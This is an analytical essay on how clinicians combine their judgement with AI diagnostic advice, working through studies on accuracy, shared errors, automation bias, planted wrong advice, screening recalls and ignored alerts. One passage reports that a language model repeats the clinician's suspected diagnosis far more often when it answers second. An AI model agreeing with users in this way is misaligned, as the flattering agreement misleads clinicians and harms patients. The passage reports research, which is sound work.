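Whether the melanoma study or the fracture study is the better guide depends on how today's systems compare with the clinicians who use them. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, a language-model system that works inside a simulated hospital record. MIRA questions a patient played by another language model, orders tests, reads the results and reaches a diagnosis. The simulated patient's answers and the test results come from the records of real emergency patients.

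Four board-certified physicians diagnosed 311 of the same cases as MIRA, under the same conditions. The cases covered eight illnesses, including appendicitis, pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them and the physicians in 78.1%. A separate group of four residents and two board-certified physicians scored 71.1%. The gap between MIRA and the board-certified physicians varied a lot by disease. In pancreatitis, MIRA scored 95.2% and the physicians 78.6%, but in pulmonary embolism the difference was marginal.

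The paper's accuracy figures and the exact p-value of its paired test (0.000287) fit only one breakdown of the 311 cases: MIRA alone was right in 48, the board-certified physicians alone in 18, both in 225 and neither in 20. MIRA was therefore right in 73% of the cases where exactly one of them was, much like the melanoma system. Because there were more than two possible diagnoses here, MIRA and the physicians could also have disagreed in some of the 20 cases where both were wrong.

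A simulated patient gives tidier answers than a frightened person in an emergency department, and the physicians had to read examination findings instead of examining patients themselves. Ferber and colleagues also can't rule out that the language model underlying MIRA saw these records in training, so they suggest treating its score as a possible upper bound. However, The Decoder points out that MIRA's base model was already outdated when the paper appeared in June 2026.

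*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with newer models. Eight physicians practising or training in Poland named the reference diagnosis as their first choice in 57.0% of primary-care consultations. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 74.0% and 70.7%. This is weaker evidence than the MIRA study because the 150 patients were invented and the company behind the study sells Doctorina, the medical system that came first with 82.0%.

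Nkansah and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 83 earlier studies, which found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but found that AI did worse than expert physicians. Its reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. On balance, a generalist who disagrees with a current language model about a common illness in a written case is probably more likely to be wrong than right. We can infer little from this about a specialist with an unusual patient, as in the fracture study.

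### What agreement is worth

When the two agree on a two-way diagnosis, they are either both right, which happens in b of all cases, or both wrong, which happens in 1 − s − c + b. The chance that an agreed diagnosis is right is therefore

b / (1 − s − c + 2b)

In the melanoma study, 853 of the 1,003 diagnoses on which the clinician and the system agreed were correct, or 85%. Clinicians were right 66% of the time overall, so the system's agreement was a good reason for more confidence but not for certainty, since 150 of the agreed diagnoses were wrong.

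A small study of rectal cancer gives a higher figure. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used software to judge from CT scans whether a tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, which affects whether patients get treatment before surgery. They compared the software's results with radiologists' staging of the same 46 patients and with what pathologists found after the operation. The software's result matched the radiologists' for 35 patients, and they report that 33 of those matching results were right (94%).

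The paper's other totals imply that the radiologists and the software were both right on 32 patients. Radiologists were right on 38 patients and the software on 37, and they disagreed on 11, which gives (38 + 37 − 11) / 2 = 32. They were therefore right in 91% of the cases where they agreed, still better than the radiologists' overall 83%, though one or two patients either way would change the result noticeably. By the same totals, the radiologists were right in six of the 11 disagreements and the software in five. The formula predicts a roughly even split when two readers are almost equally accurate, and Tsai and colleagues sensibly suggest that disagreements should prompt further review or an MRI scan.

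Agreement was weaker evidence that a diagnosis was right in an ordinary clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics that checks clinicians' decisions and responds with green, yellow or red. Physicians who later reviewed the records found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of cases where the final response on the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. Errors were less than half as common with green as with red, but about one diagnosis in five was still wrong when the assistant agreed. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a diagnostic error (their agreement was 0.23, where 1 would be perfect).

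### Why the same cases defeat both

If the clinicians' mistakes in the melanoma study had been statistically independent of the system's, the two would have been wrong together less often. Clinicians were wrong in 509 of the 1,508 decisions and the system in 296, so chance alone would have produced about 100 shared mistakes:

(509 × 296) / 1,508 ≈ 100

The actual number was 150. Wies and colleagues call the two sets of answers independent because clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the advice. Answers given separately can still be wrong on the same cases, just as students who sit the same exam in separate rooms tend to fail the same questions. If the errors had been independent and the accuracies the same, there would also have been about 605 disagreements instead of 505, giving clinicians about 100 more occasions to reconsider.

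The MIRA cases show the same thing more strongly. MIRA and the board-certified physicians were both wrong in 20 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Some of these may reflect faults in the reference standard, which was the diagnosis in the hospital's records. If that diagnosis was wrong, two correct answers would count as a shared error.

The simplest explanation for overlapping errors is that some cases are hard for everyone. MIRA and both groups of physicians did comparatively badly on pneumonia and urinary tract infections. In eight cases in the Polish study, all five AI systems chose the wrong diagnosis, and in seven of those every physician did too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a precedent from software engineering. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program, and the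 versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The clinician and the system also usually work from the same information, which may not contain the answer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier screening images for 46 breast cancers found between screening appointments. They classed 19 as true negatives, so a second reader of any kind probably would not have helped. A misleading history or a missing test result can likewise lead both the clinician and the system to the same error. Models may also reproduce clinicians' habits of thought because they are trained on text that clinicians wrote.

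Clinicians and models still differ in useful ways. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the errors of physicians and models overlapped less than those of different models. A second model could therefore catch fewer of the first one's errors than hoped. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult cases from real patients to seven AI systems, and all seven failed 11 of them. On average, two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The cases are unusual, so the failure rate doesn't describe everyday practice, but they are the kind for which a clinician most wants a second opinion.

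False alarms by radiologists and software may overlap less than the diseases they miss. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a mammography study in which radiologists and software each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but the two sets overlapped by only 13%. Radiologists and software can apparently flag ordinary tissue for different reasons.

Clinicians can unintentionally lead a language model to agree with them by telling it which diagnosis they suspect. Amoei and colleagues analysed 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model answered either before or after the clinician. The model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. A model that repeats what it has just read will agree with a wrong diagnosis about as readily as with a right one, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is correct.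 Leaving the suspected diagnosis out of the question should help, but it may not be enough, because a clinician who suspects a heart attack will also tend to write a summary that suggests one.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often the model and their clinicians are both wrong on the hospital's own cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. A hospital might reject any model for which the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

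Shared errors are so rare that this is very hard to measure. At those error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for a language model and its own clinicians. Most clinicians therefore have no local figure for how much the model's agreement raises the chance that they are right.

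### Stopping the search too early

In medicine, "premature closure" means accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. A system that agrees with the clinician gives them a reason to stop there rather than look again, as they might if it disagreed. In the melanoma study, clinicians abandoned only 13% of the wrong diagnoses that the system shared, compared with 55% of those it contradicted. The 13% figure doesn't prove that agreement stopped anyone from thinking further, because many of those clinicians might have kept the same answer after a second look without any advice. Either way, they usually kept the wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the consultation would have exposed the error.

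Stopping sooner isn't always a mistake. Diagnostic Imaging also reports a mammography study in which radiologists spent 43% less time on normal mammograms when they had AI support, and the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher than when two radiologists read unaided. The radiologists may have spent the saved time on harder images. A shorter look is dangerous for the few images that the software wrongly labels normal, because the radiologist is less likely to find what the software missed.

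### Screening, where most flags are false

The disagreement formula can mislead when a disease is rare, because it mixes two very different kinds of disagreement. Consider an invented screening programme with 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. The reader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, the system has 80% and 95%, and their errors are independent. The expected numbers, rounded, are:

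| Who flags the image | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and system | 56 | 36 | 64% |
| Reader only | 387 | 9 | 2.3% |
| System only | 489 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Neither | 9,068 | 3 | 0.03% |

When the system and the reader disagree, whichever of them flags the case alone is nearly always wrong. The system is right in 2.5% of the cases that only it flags and in 97.7% of those that only the reader flags. Across all 876 disagreements, the system is right about 44% of the time, but that figure combines these two very different rates.

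If the reader dismisses every flag that only the system raises, about 97.5% of those dismissals are right, but 12 of the 60 cancers are missed. Recalling all 489 people would find those 12, but it would also mean 477 needless recalls, or about 40 for each cancer found. A reader can therefore be right in nearly every override and still miss a fifth of the cancers in the programme. These figures do not show whether a given dismissal was reasonable. If the same tumours are hard for both the reader and the system to detect, as the evidence on shared errors suggests, the system would find fewer than 12 cancers that the reader had missed.

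*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, analysed the mammograms of 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI program each read every examination. If any of them flagged it, a group discussed the examination and decided whether to recall the woman. The last column of the table gives the number of cancers found per examination discussed.

| Who flagged the examination | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recall | Cancers per discussion |
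|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 34% | 28% |

The 22% describes only the 86 women whose images still looked suspicious after the discussion, so it isn't the chance that a flag from the AI alone is right. The discussion dismissed the other 1,800 AI-only flags, and we can't assume that cancer was present at a similar rate among those. The 1.0% in the last column is more comparable to the 2.5% in the invented example, although it leaves out any cancers among the women who weren't recalled.

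The AI's flags do seem to have faced a stricter standard in the discussion than the radiologists' flags did. The discussion led to recalls for 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, yet twice as many cancers were found in the first group. Some of the cancers the AI flagged had not yet become invasive. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that, counting only invasive cancers, the yield per recall was 13% for the AI and 3.07% for a single radiologist. That gap is smaller than the one for all cancers, but still large.

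Agreement between a radiologist and the AI was much stronger evidence of cancer than agreement between two radiologists. Discussions led to a cancer diagnosis 9.7% of the time when a radiologist and the AI had flagged the examination, and 1.4% of the time when two radiologists had. One likely reason is that radiologists have learned to worry about the same appearances, so they share some false alarms. Another is that the AI had judged every examination in the second group normal, which was itself evidence against cancer.

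Only follow-up of the women can show how many cancers the discussion wrongly dismissed. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the investigators planned to count the cancers that appeared between screenings once enough time had passed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study that ran AI on old mammograms, suggests that they would find some. The AI had flagged 25.0% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings and 25.1% of those found at the next screening three years later. In more than half of these, it had marked the exact lesion. A programme that stopped counting at the recall decision would have recorded those flags as false alarms and judged readers correct to dismiss them.

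## Following wrong advice

In a mistaken acceptance, a clinician gives up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one. This is easy to confuse with a mistake the clinician would have made without advice. Suppose AI software classifies a benign sample as cancer, and a pathologist then diagnoses cancer too. The software may have misled the pathologist, or the sample may look enough like cancer that the pathologist would have made the mistake anyway. If the pathologist had already reached that diagnosis alone, this is a shared error, and the patient would have received the same wrong diagnosis without the software.

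A clinician's diagnosis can match wrong advice because the clinician would have made the same error alone, and this can be much more common than mistakenly accepting the advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI help, in two rounds four weeks apart. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 could be mistaken acceptances, and some of those may be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists sometimes diagnose the same slide differently a month later.

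Many experiments report only how accurate clinicians were with and without the wrong advice, but that is enough to calculate a minimum. Let q be the share of cases that clinicians get right without advice, a the share of those right answers that they give up after wrong advice, and g the share of their wrong answers that they happen to correct. Their accuracy falls from q to q(1 − a) + (1 − q)g, so the size of the fall is

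qa − (1 − q)g

This is never larger than qa, so dividing the fall by q gives the smallest possible value of a.

Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 GPs pictures of ten skin lesions and asked for a diagnosis before and after advice from a fictitious AI tool. The tool was wrong about two lesions, and correct diagnoses of those two fell from 46% to 22%, so the GPs gave up at least 52% of their right answers (24 of 46 percentage points). A few GPs may have switched to a third diagnosis instead of the tool's, because they had seven options.

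### Commission and omission

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output unchecked, describes how a clinician reached a diagnosis, whereas mistaken acceptance describes how the case turned out. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist who copies a correct output without looking at the scan shows automation bias but makes no error. If another radiologist carefully rechecks the scan but is persuaded by the system's wrong answer and changes a correct diagnosis, that is mistaken acceptance without automation bias.

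Rosbach and colleagues describe two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. The clinician may act on a wrong output (a commission error) or miss something because the system failed to flag it (an omission error).

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot study that produced both kinds of error. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a label of "Normal" or "Abnormal" that supposedly came from AI, although one of the researchers had chosen it. The label was wrong for eight healthy patients and four with cancer.

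For the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal, radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan 51% of the time when they worked alone and 80–86% of the time with the label. For the four cancers labelled normal, radiologists failed to recommend a scan 3% of the time alone and 21–33% of the time with the label.

The first comparison contains many look-alikes. The radiologists were already wrong about half the time on those eight films, so we would expect roughly 60% of the wrong decisions they made with the label even without it. The second comparison shows almost entirely new errors, but it rests on very few readings. The analysis covered five radiologists and four films, or 20 readings per session. (Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth radiologist, who had begun to suspect what the experiment was about.)

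Other mammography studies have also found omission errors. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. On cancers that the detection software had missed, readers without the software recognised cancer 46% of the time and readers with it 21% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a newer study that tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the drop may not be the same size in routine screening.

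Omission errors are harder to fit into the eight cases. If the system displays "Normal", it has given an answer, and a radiologist who drops a correct suspicion because of it has made a mistaken acceptance. But many systems only issue alerts. A clinician who relies on the absence of an alert may never look closely enough to form a first diagnosis, and so has no correct diagnosis to abandon.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. A model scored the likelihood of each cause. For the conditions the model mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the model's scores and 50% with them.

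For a second group, the software hid those scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Hiding the scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did with no AI. Perhaps some of them took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent.

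The word "automation" may also overstate the role of machines in these errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

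### Physicians trained in AI literacy

If clinicians accept wrong advice because they don't know that AI makes mistakes, teaching them about those mistakes should help. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with physicians who had already been taught about them. They released *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* as a preprint in 2025 and later published the trial in *NEJM AI*.

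The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

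Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from, including the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

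Both differences are averages over all six cases, but the two groups got the same advice on three of them. If the groups performed equally well on those three, the differences on the other three would be about twice as large, or 28 and 37 points.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained comparison group. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes it hard to count mistaken acceptances. Good advice presumably led the first group to some right diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. Physicians in the second group who missed those diagnoses lacked that help, but they hadn't necessarily given up a right answer.

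The same team then tested on-screen warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This trial had 72 physicians with AI training and used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. There were again six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in the advice. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families.

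Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the interval is wide. Some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting good advice after seeing a green light, and the overall score doesn't separate this from the effect of rejecting bad advice. The warnings would be least useful when the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and different models often fail on the same cases. A wrong diagnosis could then get a green light, which might well be worse than no light.

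### Whether explanations help

An explanation ought to give clinicians something to check. If the system's reasons are bad, they can reject its answer.

In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. The same paper cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

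*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of a model's answer and its explanation separately. Each of 28 physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's step-by-step reasoning. The list improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but the reasoning added no significant improvement.

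When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times higher, and about 54 times higher once the physician had seen the reasoning. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists often mislead physicians. However, "stayed the same or got worse" includes physicians who were wrong at first and remained wrong, and even those who were right and kept their diagnosis. Physicians can't find the right answer in a list that lacks it, so much of this effect probably reflects a lack of help rather than mistaken acceptance of the list. The first estimate is also extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868.

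Physicians in this study rated the model's information much lower when the list lacked the right diagnosis. They gave their ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the low ratings may not mean that they had noticed the problem beforehand.

The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without help. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and didn't plant any.

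Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The bare answer and the list produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice support only part of this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave GPT-4's top answer in 80.0% of cases if they saw a list of five diagnoses, 30.6% if they saw the bare answer and 30.4% if they saw the reasoning. The list looks dangerous, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options may create an illusion of completeness. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

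GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on its list. Better answers may therefore explain some of the benefit. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They note that this also excludes cases where the advice could have made the most difference. Each format produced only a few wrong answers, and these differed between formats, so one unusually confusing case could change the percentages a lot.

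### Does experience protect?

The best-known evidence on whether experience helps clinicians spot a wrong answer comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI product. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

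| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The experiment had no unaided readings, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. We also can't tell whether the very experienced group was better at rejecting bad suggestions or would have rated those 12 mammograms more accurately even without advice.

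In other studies, experience seemed to offer less protection against wrong advice. In the lung cancer study described earlier, specialists followed incorrect suggestions somewhat more often than non-specialists, and in the melanoma study the most accurate clinicians abandoned correct diagnoses about as readily as everyone else. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect outputs more often.

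The disagreement may come partly from measuring different things. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI's estimates, right or wrong. Someone who generally ignores advice will rarely accept wrong advice but will also benefit less when the advice is right. Protection against wrong advice would mean accepting less of it without also rejecting more good advice.

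Skill at the particular task may matter more than years in practice. In the experiment by Micocci and colleagues, GPs who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were better at rejecting the tool's wrong diagnoses. Age and training made no clear difference. This is only tentative evidence, because only five of the 50 GPs counted as resistant to the wrong diagnoses. Still, it makes sense that knowing what to look for in a lesion would help a GP test the advice more than extra years in practice would.

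### Checking, time and the order of work

Clinicians are more likely to defer to a system when its output is hard to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped clinicians more in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

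Bernstein and colleagues tried to make checking easier by drawing a box around the suspicious area on films labelled "Abnormal". The share of cancers that radiologists missed on films wrongly labelled "Normal" fell from 33% to 21%. This is weak evidence that the boxes helped, because those films had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved effort that radiologists then spent on the other films. But the session with boxes was always the last of the four, so practice could also explain the improvement.

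Bernstein and colleagues found a smaller effect of record-keeping. When radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, they recommended unnecessary scans for 86% of the wrongly flagged films, compared with 80% when they believed the result would be deleted. The researchers suspect that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when a disagreement would be on record.

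Time pressure seems to make wrong advice more damaging without making clinicians mistakenly accept it more often. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time pathologists had for half of the images. On those images, pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight, and when they accepted a wrong one, their answers were further from the truth than without the time limit. A pathologist in a hurry may have no time to work out a compromise between their own estimate and the AI's. In theory, people should rely more on advice under pressure, but experiments outside medicine have found both more and less reliance.

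Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the advice doesn't stop clinicians from changing it. The GPs in the skin-lesion experiment recorded their answers first and still gave up at least half of the right ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. If late advice has less influence, it should do less harm when it is wrong but also less good when it is right. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one, so neither order is obviously better overall. Live consultations may differ, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance when suggestions arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient.

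### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors in the advice because real ones can be too rare to study. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group, 30% of Dratsch's main set of mammograms, 20% of Micocci's skin lesions and 13% of Bernstein's X-rays. In the lung pathology trial, where the AI made the errors itself, the advice was wrong 2.3% of the time. Sánchez and others reasonably object that experiments with so many errors can't show how much harm occurs in practice.

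The objection is decisive against some uses of these numbers but not all. The frequency of mistaken acceptances depends on how often the system is wrong (e), how often the clinician would have been right in those cases (q) and how often the clinician then gives up the right answer (a):

mistaken acceptances per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × e × q × a

Suppose clinicians would have been right in 80% of the cases where the system is wrong, but abandon half of those correct answers to follow its advice. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would then cause 120 mistaken acceptances per 1,000 cases, and one that is wrong 2% of the time would cause 8. Experiments that deliberately add wrong advice raise the system's error rate, so their totals can't be used to estimate the total in a hospital.

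Planted errors can also increase q, because a researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, while real systems tend to fail on cases that clinicians also find hard. In the lung pathology trial, the pathologists were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, so it could have changed at most 39 right answers to wrong ones. The 12 possible mistaken acceptances amount to only about 2 per 1,000 readings overall.

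Experimental conditions could raise or lower a. Clinicians who keep noticing errors may become suspicious, so an experiment full of errors could underestimate how readily they accept a wrong answer from a system that is nearly always right. Radiologists using the embolism software described earlier rejected far fewer of its flags by the second year. But participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully. The GPs in Micocci's study even knew that no real AI was involved.

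Studies of mistakes that AI models actually made suggest that clinicians give up a sizeable share of their right answers when the AI is wrong. In the lung trial, pathologists gave up at least 31% of theirs (12 of at most 39), though part of that may be ordinary inconsistency. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50%, so they lost at least 19% of their right treatment decisions. However, the researchers in that study selected cases so that clinicians saw many of the model's mistakes. The evidence that clinicians give up right answers is therefore quite strong, but how often this happens in ordinary practice is much less certain.

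### What happened to patients

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. Most used written cases or old images, and Spitzer and colleagues say they did not assess the harm that wrong decisions could cause.

Two of the experiments asked what clinicians would do next. GPs in Micocci's study chose the right management plan 25% of the time when the advice was wrong, down from 54%. One of the two lesions was a cancer that the tool classified as benign, so a wrong plan could have meant sending a patient with cancer home. In the respiratory failure study, each wrong decision meant giving an unnecessary treatment or withholding a necessary one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that withholding treatment may do more harm in this illness.

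The best evidence from real patients concerns the overall effect of AI support. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group probably missed some cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, but not enough to detectably increase missed cancers overall. This is reassuring about this programme and its software, but it doesn't show how many individual women were worse off, because the additional cancers found with the AI's help could offset those missed because of it.

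### Where the error began

In a confirmed mistaken acceptance, the error originates with the system, and the clinician contributes by failing to catch it. This failure is different from making a mistake in the first reading and needs a different remedy. If a dermatologist recognised a melanoma and then deferred to the software, more practice at recognising melanomas won't help much, but better ways to test the software's answer might.

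The system's mistake may result from problems such as biased training data, a badly chosen cut-off, or incomplete information from the clinician. For example, if a physician leaves an important symptom out of the summary for a language model, the model may give an answer that is reasonable for the patient described but wrong for the actual patient. A physician who then abandons a correct diagnosis for that answer has still wrongly accepted the advice, but the error began with the incomplete summary.

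Responsibility is less clear for omission errors. When the system fails to flag a disease and the clinician stops looking, the clinician makes a separate mistake by not examining the case properly. The missed diagnosis may then originate with both the system and the clinician, as in a shared error, even though the clinician might have found the disease without the system.

Attributing an error to wrong advice requires knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. If a hospital had kept only the AI outputs and final diagnoses from the lung pathology trial, all 93 errors that matched the AI's would have looked like mistaken acceptances, although the AI was the sole source of at most 12.

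## Overriding the system

Clinicians who keep their own diagnosis when it differs from the system's avoid accepting wrong advice, but they will sometimes reject correct advice. Correct and mistaken overrides look the same at the time, because in both cases the clinician's diagnosis seems right to them and differs from the system's.

A clinician's confidence does little to distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a survey from 2020, twelve German dermatologists diagnosed images of moles and rated how sure they were, then saw a system's answers. Their average confidence in their first diagnosis was 61% when the system correctly contradicted them and 63% when it wrongly did so. They kept 54% of their wrong diagnoses against correct advice and 61% of their right diagnoses against wrong advice.

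The system's confidence was a much better guide. In these disagreements it averaged 65% when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong, and the dermatologists could see the figure for each image. They seem to have used it only a little, since the system's confidence averaged 63% when they switched to its answer and 54% when they didn't.

### Alerts that nobody read

Calling a decision an override implies that the clinician considered the advice and rejected it, but hospital records seldom show whether this happened. Penda Health, whose Kenyan clinics use the language-model assistant described earlier, met this problem when it tracked how many visits clinicians "left in red", meaning that the assistant's last response on some part of the visit was still a red alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, written by Penda and OpenAI staff with OpenAI's funding, gives three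 possible reasons. The clinician may not have seen the alert or may have seen it without reading it, neither of which is an override, or may have read it and decided not to act.

Two deaths during that study show how similar the records can look. For an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, the assistant produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing. At that stage the software didn't display red alerts reliably or record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician overrode them. The assistant also produced red alerts for a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, but that patient's clinician was in the comparison group, for whom the software ran silently, and so couldn't have overridden them.

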